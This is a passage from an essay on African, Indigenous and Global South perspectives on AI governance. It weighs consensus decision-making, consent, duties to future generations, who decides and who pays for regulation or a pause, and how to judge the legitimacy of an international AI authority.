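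Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who works in South Africa, turned the ideal into a principle for judging acts. In 2007 he proposed that an act is right insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord. Harmony, in his sense, combines shared identity with solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and pursue common ends. They show solidarity when they care about each other's welfare and help each other for the other person's sake. Colleagues who meet every target together but ignore a sick workmate share an identity without solidarity. Metz later based human dignity on the capacity for such relationships, so a government may not sacrifice one person to increase harmony among everyone else.

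African philosophers disagree about how much a community may ask of its members. Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian, argued that the community comes first and that people acquire personhood by degrees as they take on its duties. Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian, replied that individuals can also judge their community and have rights against it. A villager who objects to her chief's deal with an AI company would have a much stronger case under Gyekye's view.

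The technologist Sabelo Mhlambi applied Ubuntu to AI in a 2020 paper. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he argues that relationships, rather than rationality, make someone a person. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) therefore describes the harms of automated decisions as violations of relational personhood. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because people with similar records have defaulted. A rights lawyer would ask whether the bank discriminated against her. On Mhlambi's view, the bank also wronged her by ignoring the neighbours who know her and would vouch for her.

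Mhlambi also objects that the resources for building such systems are in very few hands. Together with Metz's principle, this gives an argument for government regulation that doesn't depend on any accident:

1. People should relate to one another by sharing ends and caring about each other's good.
2. A few companies decide what AI systems do in other people's schools, clinics and offices.
3. The people who depend on these systems have no part in choosing the ends, and the companies answer to their owners.
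4. This is a relationship of command, even if the systems work well.
5. Governments should therefore make the companies share control with the people who depend on them.

The argument is strong for AI that stands in for other people but rather weak for a model that designs batteries. A sceptic could object that its fourth step would apply equally to medicines, since people in Lusaka have no say in what a Swiss drug company makes and few think that its drugs insult their humanity. But AI, unlike a drug, can enter relationships. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, discusses chatbots that "listen, respond and even console" without sharing in human social life. *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* suggests that AI care for the elderly may be more controversial in Africa than elsewhere, because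 people develop as moral persons by looking after the old. Segun, in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, fears a similar conflict when companies push AI into every part of life.

Ubuntu also affects what a law should require. Most privacy rules let individuals consent to the use of their own data, but data about one person often affects others, as the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) points out. A man who uploads his DNA reveals something about his brothers, who never agreed. A law that accounted for this would require some kind of collective permission as well as each user's consent. Accountability Lab Zimbabwe's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ubuntu* (2025) describes an event where panellists went further and discussed knowledge itself as a commons.

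### Wiredu and decision by consensus

Mhlambi said in a 2019 talk that Ubuntu calls for "processes of cooperation and collaboration" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention*, 2019). Wiredu, an Ashanti from Ghana, described such a process in detail.

Wiredu's *Democracy by Consensus* starts from the premise that people have a moral right, in normal circumstances, not to have their interests affected without their consent, whether by others' "actions or forbearances". An exploiter's interests, however, carry no weight against those of the people he exploits. Wiredu thinks majority rule violates this right whenever 51 per cent of a parliament ignores the rest. In a country with several ethnic groups, the same people may lose every time.

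Wiredu's alternative relies on distinguishing agreement about what is true or right from agreement about what to do. He denies that people can compromise on beliefs. A minister can't come to believe that AI is dangerous just to reach agreement with a colleague. But people can modify their proposals until everyone can accept one of them, even if nobody thinks it ideal. A government that fears human extinction and a government that fears unemployment could agree on the same licensing scheme. They would resemble Sunstein's judges, except that Wiredu expects them to discuss their reasons first.

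This is a good argument for multistakeholder governance. Wiredu suggests giving bodies such as trade unions, religious groups and universities seats in the governing assembly, alongside elected members. He doesn't mention companies. He would probably distrust a forum that AI companies paid for, since he complains about the use of money to manipulate American voters.

Some African philosophers doubt the history behind the proposal. Wiredu presents it as partly a return to Ashanti practice, in which each lineage chose a head to sit on the town council. Ani (2021), in *The Challenge of Working with Believable Instead of Historically Verifiable Claims*, objects that Wiredu's main source, a book by Kofi Busia on Ashanti chiefs, doesn't contain the word "consensus". He also finds a tension between Wiredu's claims that the Ashanti had no old word for voting and that they deliberately rejected majority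 decisions. Busia's later work weakens the objection about the source, because he wrote there that councillors aimed at unanimity and "talked until this was achieved" (quoted in Oladipo, *Tradition and the Quest for Democracy in Africa*). But Busia was a politician as well as a scholar, and he wrote long after the British conquest.

Even if the councils were unanimous, only their members had agreed. Wiredu notes that Athens gave women and slaves no vote. The Ashanti also kept slaves, who presumably had no part in the consensus.

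Inaccurate history can also do harm. Ani's example is Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, who based his socialism on the belief that Africans had traditionally owned everything in common. When people refused to comply, his government used force. Ani would rather judge consensus on its merits than on its supposed past. Wiredu could accept this, since he never claimed that the old societies were always harmonious.

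Consensus suits a town better than it suits the world. Wiredu says it requires patience, respect and freedom from "overweening ambitions for power". These qualities are scarce among countries and companies racing to build AI. Oladipo adds that the old councils owed their authority to a shared founder and the community's gods, and that they ranked clans. He wants modern states to replace these arrangements with a constitution and strong local self-government. Ani (2020) doubts that countries can do without parties and elections unless they find another way to get better leaders.

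A consensus system also needs a default rule for when people still disagree, and the choice of default could matter more than the discussion itself. If companies may train any model until everyone agrees to stop them, a single government can keep the race going by refusing. A ban on all training until everyone agrees to lift it would instead let a single government block development everywhere.

### From a slow process to a halt

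In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), Mhlambi says that a process that looks for fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and adds, "But that's fine." For him, slowness is a side effect of including people and treating them properly, so a developer who somehow included everyone in a week would have no reason to wait longer.

To argue for a halt, a supporter of Ubuntu would need to add that today's developers exclude so many of the people they affect that they should stop until those people can take part. A Catholic could use Leo's encyclical to argue for a halt that ends on the same condition.

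A supporter could also argue that a catastrophe would destroy every relationship that Ubuntu values. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, are wary of this kind of argument. They don't dismiss the risk of extinction, but they think its drama distracts from harms that are already happening, such as biased diagnoses, false information and threats to privacy. They also distrust the people giving the warnings, many of whom work for companies that profit from AI. Others are longtermists, who believe that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Few come from poorer countries, whose people are often missing even from the data. In 2018 the World Economic Forum reported that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique generated none.

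Jecker and colleagues want people to weigh the risk of extinction from AI against other dangers and AI's benefits. They mention halicin and abaucin, two antibiotics that researchers found with AI's help. They think it is inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. A supporter of a halt could agree and ask governments to do more about those dangers too.

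Jecker and colleagues briefly argue that Ubuntu can be a "family first" ethic, which allows some partiality towards people who are alive now. This argument works against longtermists who give strangers in the distant future the same weight as their own family. It works much less well against someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years, because that catastrophe would kill people who are alive now, including family. Jecker and colleagues also cite the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who finds in African thought a sense of family that includes past and future generations. On that view, putting family first is also a reason to protect descendants.

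Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits, or read no headlines. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment people rated the impact of present harms lower after reading them, but the result did not recur in the next experiment. This is fairly good evidence about what American and British readers think just after seeing a headline. It doesn't show whether foundations and governments move money away from present problems, a shift that also worries Jecker and colleagues.

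*Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a BMJ post about a paper, recommends starting with the power of the large technology companies. This recommendation fits the Ubuntu argument for regulation better than it fits a pause, because the same companies would still hold that power when the pause ended. Ubuntu can even count against a pause, since Tech Policy Press's *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* uses it to argue that African countries should build their own lasting AI capability, and a badly designed pause could prevent that.

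### What Indigenous groups have asked for

The best-known Indigenous text on AI is the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops Position Paper* (2020). Davidson (2020) reports that it grew out of two workshops and twenty months of discussion among people from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. It includes essays, artworks and poems alongside design guidelines, and its contributors didn't try to present a single view.

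The P2P Foundation's *Guidelines for Indigenous-Centred AI Design* asks developers to work with particular communities, respect their control over their data, and take responsibility for a machine's whole life, from the mining of its materials to its disposal. It doesn't ask anyone to stop training large models. It defines "ethical" as "aligning with Indigenous perspectives". A team that wants to work with a Hawaiian community can use that definition, but the definition doesn't give outsiders a reason to accept the guidelines.

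In 2018 Te Mana Raraunga, a network of Māori researchers and data specialists, published principles of data sovereignty, under which Māori should govern data about Māori people, language and resources, and decide which data to restrict and which to open. In some contexts, collective rights over data take priority over individual rights, which would worry Gyekye. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media put similar ideas into practice. It recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech, built its own speech-recognition software and refused to sell the recordings to a foreign company.

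Ziesche connects the Māori concept of *mauri*, the force or quality of being alive, with the risk that AI could end life on earth. The connection is Ziesche's own, so it isn't evidence that Māori oppose advanced AI.

In August 2025 the UN made AI the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples, with the slogan "Defending Rights, Shaping Futures". The rights that Indigenous peoples defend include a right to refuse, though the slogan suggests taking part in AI more than stopping it.

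### Consent that includes refusal

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, and several of its articles refer to free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody threatens or bribes the community, prior if the request comes before the decision, and informed if the community knows what it is agreeing to. The community may say yes, say no or set conditions. Applying this standard to AI would answer Dylan Baker's complaint that people who attend meetings about AI can discuss everything except whether to build it.

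The Declaration is stricter about some decisions than others. It rules out moving a people from its land, or storing hazardous materials there, without its consent. For new laws and for projects such as mines, states must consult the people affected "in order to obtain" their consent, and lawyers disagree about what happens if they refuse. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, wrote in 2009 that the Declaration doesn't create a general veto, but that a serious and direct threat to a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against going ahead without its consent. Many Indigenous organisations want more than a presumption, since a government that only has to consult can approve a mine even when the people affected object.

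Someone could extend the rule to AI like this:

1. A people may refuse a project that could gravely damage its life or land.
2. Advanced AI could do that to every people.
3. Its developers have not asked them.
4. The developers should therefore stop until they have asked and received consent.

If the last step requires everyone's consent, the pause will never end, because at least one of several thousand peoples will refuse. A universal veto would also apply to the pause itself, because Wiredu's principle covers refraining from action as well as acting. A patient waiting for a cure could say that nobody obtained her consent to the pause.

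The rule avoids this problem when it concerns land. A people can refuse a mine on its own territory because the company had no prior claim to dig there and can look elsewhere. No people has a similar claim over all the world's computers. The table uses invented cases to show how a refusal burdens more people as the thing being refused gets larger.

| What a people refuses | What happens | Who bears the cost |
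|---|---|---|
| The use of its recorded speech to train a model | The company leaves the recordings out | Mostly the company |
| A data centre on its land | The company builds elsewhere or uses less power | The company, and members who wanted the jobs |
| AI in its own schools and clinics | The community uses other methods | Members who wanted AI |
| The training of more capable models anywhere | Everyone waits | Everyone who would have benefited |

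Advocates of data sovereignty mostly focus on the upper rows, where a refusal is easiest to justify. Refusal protects a people from exploitation but not from a model that attacks power stations on another continent, so that people also needs a say in the last row.

Anaya's presumption could give it one. The graver the danger, the stronger the reason developers would need to proceed without consent. Wiredu's account of compromise also helps, because a people that would prefer no advanced AI at all could accept a rule that removes the threat it fears most. Forst's standard would then exclude refusals that claim a privilege.

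Applied in this way, consent justifies a delay, because a company that trains a dangerous model first and consults people afterwards has not obtained prior consent. It doesn't justify a halt until everyone agrees. The delay would have to be long enough for communities to learn what developers plan, debate it among themselves and reply. They would also have to decide who replies for them.

### Duties to later generations

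People who hold something in trust for their descendants have a further reason to wait. Under the Great Law of the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of six nations in what is now New York State and Canada, chiefs must think of the coming generations. In a version published in 1916, these include people "whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground". Oren Lyons, an Onondaga faithkeeper, describes this as a duty to consider the seventh generation. Te Mana Raraunga similarly asks Māori to protect future generations from harm when making decisions about data.

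A trustee may take risks, but may not risk losing everything for a quick gain. If advanced AI went badly wrong, later generations might be unable to undo the damage, whereas they could end a pause at any time. The argument is strongest for a short pause, because a long one could also cause losses that descendants can't reverse, such as the deaths of grandparents whom new medicines would have saved.

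AI may also help to save languages whose last fluent speakers are old, and this work can't wait long. But Te Hiku Media built its software from a few hundred hours of speech, and a halt that covered only the most capable models would not stop this kind of work.

Trusteeship doesn't depend on giving equal weight to trillions of future strangers, as the longtermist calculation does. An Onondaga chief can care about the seventh generation because they will be Onondaga. For the same reason, his duty is mainly to his own people. He needs another premise, perhaps about being a good neighbour, to justify stopping an AI company in California for everyone's sake.

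### Other beings as relations

Metz makes human relationships central, but many Indigenous writers count animals, rivers, winds or stones among their relatives. In the 2018 essay *Making Kin with the Machines*, Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite ask whether AI could join them. They write from Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota perspectives without merging them into one view. Kite begins with Lakota ideas about stones, so the question extends to the minerals inside a computer. Under the 2020 guidelines, each community decides what place, if any, AI has in its circle of relationships.

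These writers can ask how to treat a machine without first showing that it is conscious. The University of Ottawa's *Designing Ethical AI Through Indigenous-Centred Approaches* reports that Lewis wants AI to help "all humans and non-humans" to flourish. If AI could be a relative, one might argue for a pause because nobody should bring a relative into the world before working out what they owe it. A follower of Ubuntu might reject the premise that AI could be a relative, since chatbots, as Naidoo describes them, only simulate social life.

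Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, claims that many Indigenous American and African cosmologies treat powerful non-human agents as partners in mutual obligations rather than as adversaries. He thinks these traditions could make people less anxious about AI, though he grants that some fears about it are legitimate. His generalisation covers hundreds of peoples, and he gives few details about any of them. It also makes the non-human agents sound safer than they often are in these traditions. Several Algonquian-speaking peoples tell stories about the windigo, a cannibal whose hunger grows as it eats. In some stories it was once a relative, and people have to cure it or kill it.

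## Objections about who decides and who pays

People who share the values behind a rule may still object to who imposes it and who bears the burden. Scholars from all these traditions might agree that nobody should train an AI model able to shut down power stations. A Confucian official in Hanoi and a Catholic bishop in Kinshasa could still reject that rule if they learned that five American companies had drafted it, that Washington would enforce it, and that their own hospitals would wait longer for better diagnoses.

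Governments of developing countries often make this sort of objection. According to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that these countries can't be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". In that month's UN debate, 128 delegations spoke about AI, compared with only five delegations four years earlier.

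Critics of the three demands say that multistakeholder governance favours those who can afford to attend its meetings, that regulation spreads a few governments' rules to other countries, and that a pause protects the leading companies.

### Who gets a vote

A large AI company can send lawyers to every meeting about AI rules, while a small charity in Dhaka may not be able to pay for one flight. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite research showing that how much groups other than governments participate in international bodies depends largely on their money. They ask whether the gap in resources between technology companies and civil society will distort AI governance in the same way. Some governments also have trouble attending. In April 2026 the G77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, asked for travel support for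 their representatives at the UN's Global Dialogue.

Many governments conclude that states should make the rules as sovereign equals, with the same legal standing whatever their size or wealth. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) put sovereign equality first among China's five principles for governing AI. He said that all countries have "the right to AI development" and may take part in decisions and share the results on an equal footing. He also called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and warned against defining national security too broadly. In July 2026 Uruguay delivered the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which describes the UN as "the most legitimate and inclusive forum". The coalition wants member states at the centre, with respect for their sovereignty and "policy space", meaning their freedom to choose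 their own policies.

China and the G77 are both willing to include non-governmental groups in discussions of AI governance, but there is disagreement about who should make the decisions afterwards. The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq delivered, welcomed a platform for governments, academics, companies and civil society. In its 2023 initiative on AI governance, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs encouraged "active involvement from multiple stakeholders". The Global Dialogue roughly matches both positions. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes a programme with separate plenary sessions for governments alongside the mixed ones, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations.

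The best reply to the case for sovereign equality is that a government might not speak for its people. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) gives the example of Kenya's national digital identity system. The Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission sued the government, arguing that the system violated the rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. In a forum where only states spoke, the Kenyan government would have represented the people who were suing it.

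In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights is illegitimate, so its consent cannot make an international body legitimate. A defender of sovereignty could answer that requiring every state's consent at least protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane think this protection does not justify giving every tyranny a veto. They add that weak states hold a majority in most international bodies and have more to fear from powerful states that act outside those bodies.

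That is a good argument against unanimity but not against majority voting by states, which would give weak countries some protection without giving any tyrant a veto. Companies could then give evidence without voting, and public money could pay for groups like the Nubian Rights Forum to attend and contradict their own governments.

### Rules from a few capitals

Png cites an inventory in which Europe and North America account for 58 per cent of frameworks for AI policy and governance, and Africa for 1.4 per cent. She attributes this imbalance partly to coloniality, the inequality that outlasted colonial rule and that international institutions can reproduce even when their staff mean well.

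People who write rules tend to cover the harms they know about. Png mentions workers in poorer countries who label data for AI companies and whose employers sometimes refuse to pay them. She also describes companies testing products where the law is weak, as Cambridge Analytica did when it used its election software in Kenya and Nigeria before using it in Western democracies. Even an excellent law about dangerous models could address neither problem. People who import a rule can also overlook what a technology means locally. A digital identity card reminds some South Africans of the apartheid register that classified them by race.

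More invitations won't necessarily help. Png uses the term "paradox of participation" for bodies that include people from poorer countries while the money, the agenda and the decisions stay where they were. She proposes three roles for these participants:

- They challenge rules and institutions that exclude them, for example by suing governments or campaigning for moratoriums on facial recognition.
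- They say what counts as harm, because they have experience of it that officials in Brussels or Washington lack.
- They supply other ways of governing, such as coalitions of developing countries, or schemes like those in Brazil and India that give citizens direct access to state institutions.

Png explains well why attendance is poor evidence of consent. Her account helps less in deciding whose view should prevail when Southern participants disagree, as Kenya's government and its critics did. She recognises that the term "Global South" hides such differences, and that China's technology companies make North and South harder to distinguish.

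Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) is more specific. It presents the organisation's Just AI Framework and mechanisms that African scholars and practitioners recommend. They want the law to treat the result as "administrative action" when an algorithm helps to decide who gets welfare or credit, or whom the police investigate. The decision would then have to be lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair, like any other official decision. Citizen-led councils could suspend harmful systems and order changes to their design. Communities would assess a system's likely effects using local knowledge, including Ubuntu, and African countries would build shared computing centres to depend less on foreign companies.

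This is regulation, and a council of citizens that can switch off a system has more power than most regulators. The organisation's complaint is about who holds that power. It also wants to end "arbitrary, unilateral restrictions" on access to advanced AI. That description would fit an American company withholding a model from Africans without explanation, but not a halt that African governments had helped to negotiate for published reasons.

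Defenders of regulation can reply that one place's law doesn't always burden people elsewhere. If California makes a Californian company test its model, the company bears the burden and Kenyans are safer. Waiting until every country had agreed wouldn't help Kenyans. But the reply fails when a law does burden people elsewhere. For instance, if California made a Nairobi developer follow procedures that do nothing for safety before selling software to a Nairobi clinic, Californians would be governing Kenyans, who have no vote in California.

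### Whose lead a pause protects

In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy predicts that in an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate". He works for the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates supports, and estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former US competition regulator, thinks a freeze would force the rivals it locked out to sell to a market leader or close. Bellamy isn't neutral, because his employer would lose from a freeze, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

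Whether it applies depends on what the halt covers. If nobody may train any new model, the institute stays six months behind for as long as the halt lasts. If the halt covers only models more capable than any that exist, the institute could catch up, as could developers in Cairo or Jakarta. Catching up would take the institute about six months at the leaders' recent pace.

Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, points out that the leaders also have more computing power, money and customers. A ceiling on capability wouldn't remove those advantages. Third World Network, a group that campaigns on development, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American models received about 93 per cent of visits to language model websites in August 2025. But the American companies would have these advantages without a halt too, and might extend them, so a ceiling could leave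 the gap narrower than it would otherwise be.

The objection is stronger when keeping a lead is part of the plan. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei wants AI companies to pace their work and democracies to stay ahead of China. The headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* quotes China's description of the slowdown calls as a "Cold War tactic". A Chinese citizen could accept a limit that applied equally to American companies, but has little reason to accept one meant to keep China behind. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed that the United States and China negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that people stay in control. Her plan treats the two leaders alike, but other countries would have to live with terms they had no part in negotiating.

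### The right to development

Governments can put the complaint about a pause in legal terms. The UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development says that every person and all peoples are entitled to participate in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) traces this right through other texts. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a binding treaty, includes it in Article 22, and the UN's declaration on Indigenous peoples says they have the right to set their own priorities for development. The right to development is still more contested than most human rights. The United States voted against the 1986 Declaration, which isn't binding.

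A people can use the right to development against its own government as well as against foreigners. After Kenya evicted the Endorois from their land to make a game reserve, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated this right. A president who opposes a halt on AI by citing the right should therefore be able to show that the training would benefit the country's people, and not just its ministers or its richest companies.

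Most texts on AI governance treat development as a goal, not a right that anyone can claim. The UN set up the Global Dialogue partly to help AI serve its development goals and close digital divides. The G77 calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue", but in its July statement it asks only for voluntary financing and doesn't mention the right to development. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) similarly recommends sharing the benefits. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls AI an "international public good". Ma goes furthest by claiming a "right to AI development", though this could be narrower than the right in the 1986 Declaration.

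The difference matters for a pause, because a country can develop without developing AI. Most countries have never built a passenger jet, but their people still benefit from air travel. But the G77 wants developing countries to be able to shape the technology as well as use it, and the 1986 right includes participation. A ban on training any new AI models would deny a country's engineers the chance to learn. A halt limited to the most capable models would take little from them for now, since they can't yet build such models.

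Kriebitz and colleagues also discuss the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a way to divide burdens fairly. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, all countries shared responsibility for the climate but only industrialised ones had binding emissions targets. For AI, it would make more sense for every country to accept the same limit on dangerous training, and for the richer ones to pay most of the cost, than to follow Kyoto and stop only American and Chinese companies. One more country's emissions make climate change only slightly worse, whereas one sufficiently dangerous model could cause a catastrophe wherever someone trained it.

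### A worked example of the cost

Imagine a country with 50 million people, an economy of $100 billion a year and no company able to train the most capable models. Only one figure in this example comes from a published estimate. According to The Straits Times, the International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could make Sub-Saharan Africa's economy roughly 4 per cent larger within ten years if conditions are favourable.

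Assume the imaginary country would gain the same, with the gain rising evenly from 0.4 per cent of output in the first year to 4 per cent in the tenth. If the economy doesn't otherwise grow, AI adds $22 billion over the ten years. Now suppose a two-year halt begins immediately.

1. If the halt delayed every benefit of AI by two years, the country would gain only $14.4 billion by the end of the decade, so it would lose $7.6 billion.
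2. But people can keep using existing models during a halt on training. If these models account for three-quarters of the gain, the halt delays only the other quarter, and the loss falls to $1.9 billion.
3. Suppose the countries with leading developers also provide shared access, meaning cheap use of existing models and the computing power and training to go with it. If this raises the country's gain from existing models by a tenth, it brings in an extra $1.65 billion.
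4. A payment of $500 million on top would leave the country slightly better off than with no halt.

| Terms of the two-year halt (illustrative) | Net effect over ten years | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| All benefits of AI arrive two years late | −$7.6 billion | −$152 |
| Only benefits from new models arrive late; no help | −$1.9 billion | −$38 |
| The same, with shared access | −$0.25 billion | −$5 |
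| The same, with shared access and $500 million in compensation | +$0.25 billion | +$5 |

The result depends most on how much of the gain comes from existing models. The World Bank has said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, which would make any delay far more harmful. But it also says these countries must quickly address shortages of electricity, internet connections and skills. If a clinic has no reliable electricity, its patients will miss out on AI whether or not the training of larger models is halted.

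The table also leaves out safety. If an AI catastrophe would cost the country a full year's output, a halt without any help would break even if it made the catastrophe 1.9 percentage points less likely. With shared access, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. People who think the danger is negligible will reject both, while those who expect millions of deaths may find the calculation irrelevant.

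A halt can be unfair even if its benefits cover its costs. The imaginary country did nothing to create the danger, while the companies that created it would keep their profits and also become safer. If a billion people lived in countries like this one, compensating them in full without shared access would cost $38 billion. Voluntary funds might raise that much, but nobody would be obliged to contribute.

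### Testing the authority behind a rule

Buchanan and Keohane offer a standard for judging whether an international body has the right to rule. They don't require it to be just, because people disagree about justice and need working institutions to make progress towards it. Their standard has three parts:

- **Consent:** democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution.
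- **Conduct:** it doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, no feasible alternative would do much more good, and its behaviour roughly matches its stated aims and procedures.
- **Openness to challenge:** it gives outsiders the information and reasons they need to judge it, and lets them contest its goals and whom it answers to.

The last part is especially useful for AI, where insiders know far more than everyone else. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic look at it. A buyer may reasonably assume the worst. They also warn that an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, has long answered mainly to its biggest donors. An AI inspectorate that answered only to the US and Chinese governments would have the same fault.

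Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, China's consent would do nothing for an AI authority's legitimacy because China isn't a democracy, although the authority could hardly work without China. Buchanan and Keohane concede that democracies also tend to be rich and may neglect the world's poorest people, which is partly why they add outside scrutiny. The standard also relies on human rights, so it is again open to the charge of being Western in origin. However, the rights they treat as least controversial are physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence, which are easier to defend from other traditions than a full list would be. More seriously, they wrote about institutions that rarely use force, and an AI authority that could shut down a data centre should have to pass a stricter test.

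Tallberg and colleagues suggest judging AI governance by justice (who owes what to whom) and democracy (who has power over whom). Each standard applies both to how people make a rule and to what the rule does, which gives four categories. The questions below apply these categories to a halt.

| | How people made the rule | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Did countries without leading developers have a fair share of influence over the terms? | Who becomes safer, who loses income, and do those who gain compensate those who lose? |
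| Democracy | Did the people affected have a say, directly or through representatives? | Can they find out how the authority uses its power, and make it respond? |

Tallberg and colleagues propose a research agenda, so they don't say how well a rule must do in each category. But the categories show why money can't settle every complaint. A secret deal between two governments might compensate the Congo generously but give its people no say. Even an open vote among all countries might leave the Congo with most of the cost.

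### Which objections defeat a demand

An objection defeats a demand if no change to the demand's terms could answer it. Few of the objections here defeat multistakeholder governance, regulation or a pause in general, but they do defeat some versions of each.

The complaint about well-funded companies succeeds against a forum in which AI companies vote on the rules that bind them, but not against one in which states vote, companies advise, and poorer participants have the money and freedom to disagree. The complaint about colonial patterns succeeds against a law that lets one government decide how another country's schools and clinics may use AI. Catholics could also reject such a law on the principle of subsidiarity. Governments could still regulate their own developers, though they should ask people abroad which harms to look for.

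The objection that a halt would preserve the leaders' advantage is decisive against a freeze on all new training, because a ceiling on capability would deal with the most dangerous models with less harm to everyone who is behind. If the ceiling is temporary, the objection is a reason to attach conditions, such as shared access, compensation and a date on which the ceiling lapses unless the countries it binds renew it.

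A sudden danger could justify acting before anyone had agreed to these conditions. A city may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading, but it then owes the owner compensation. Similarly, governments that halted training in an emergency would owe compensation to the countries that lost out, and would need those countries' agreement to continue the halt once there was time to ask.

A government can have a good reason to vote against a proposal even if it objects only to the terms. If the countries with leading developers refuse to share access or pay compensation, a government in Kinshasa can reasonably reject the halt they propose, even though it would have accepted a fairer one.

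## What states and publics accept

A government may vote against a halt because it rejects the underlying values, the terms or the countries proposing it, and a vote in favour is just as hard to interpret. Evidence of what states and publics accept therefore can't prove that a demand is justified, but it has two other uses.

One use of opinion surveys is to show when people are wrong about those they claim to speak for. If a minister says that his people regard AI regulation as a foreign idea, a survey in which most of them ask for it refutes him, though it doesn't settle what their religion requires. Claims of agreement also need checking, as the later misuse of UNESCO's 1947–48 survey showed.

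The other use concerns authority. A company may have a duty not to endanger people even if no one has voted on it, but a foreign inspector usually needs some agreement before entering a data centre. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an AI authority would have a weaker claim to rule if rights-respecting democracies rejected it, even if its rules were wise.

### Counting principles in documents

The easiest way to look for agreement is to count the principles that official documents mention. Two such counts were published before ChatGPT's release. In 2019, Anna Jobin and two colleagues compared 84 sets of AI guidelines and found five recurring principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. None appeared in all 84. The next year, a Harvard team led by Jessica Fjeld compared 36 documents and found eight themes, including safety and human control.

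Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, studied 47 newer texts, most of them non-binding, from governments, international bodies, companies and campaign groups. They used software to find words that are unusually common in these texts compared with ordinary American English, then read the passages containing them. Safety, human-centredness and fairness came out well ahead of the other principles. Nine words connected with safety appear 2,410 times. "Security" appears in 38 of the texts and "discrimination" in 34, and 33 mention international human rights law.

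There is less agreement than these numbers suggest. "Safety" is most closely associated with the word "function", and "security" with "national". An engineer who tests a hospital's software for failures and a ministry that blocks a foreign model would both add to the count for safety, though they might not support each other's actions.

Grammar also hides disagreement over who must follow a rule. The drafters write "protection" far more often than "protect". A sentence with the verb normally has to name someone who protects, whereas "the protection of privacy is essential" leaves open whether the job belongs to a company, a regulator or the user. The drafters have therefore agreed on a rule without settling whom it binds. Qiu and Cheng argue that such nouns make a consensus look settled and make the rules harder to enforce.

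Human oversight has a similar problem. The EU's ethics guidelines tie the necessary amount to the risk and give organisations a questionnaire for assessing themselves. Two companies could fill it in honestly and still supervise the same system quite differently. Meanwhile, an engineering standard in the collection defines an intelligent system partly by its ability to work with little or no human intervention.

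The study also has limits as a measure of acceptance. Its texts go up to 2024, and it leaves out the EU's AI Act because it is too long. A word count gives a passing mention the same weight as a firm commitment. The texts borrow from one another. The G20, a group of large economies, took its 2019 AI principles from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, so the two sets of principles are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

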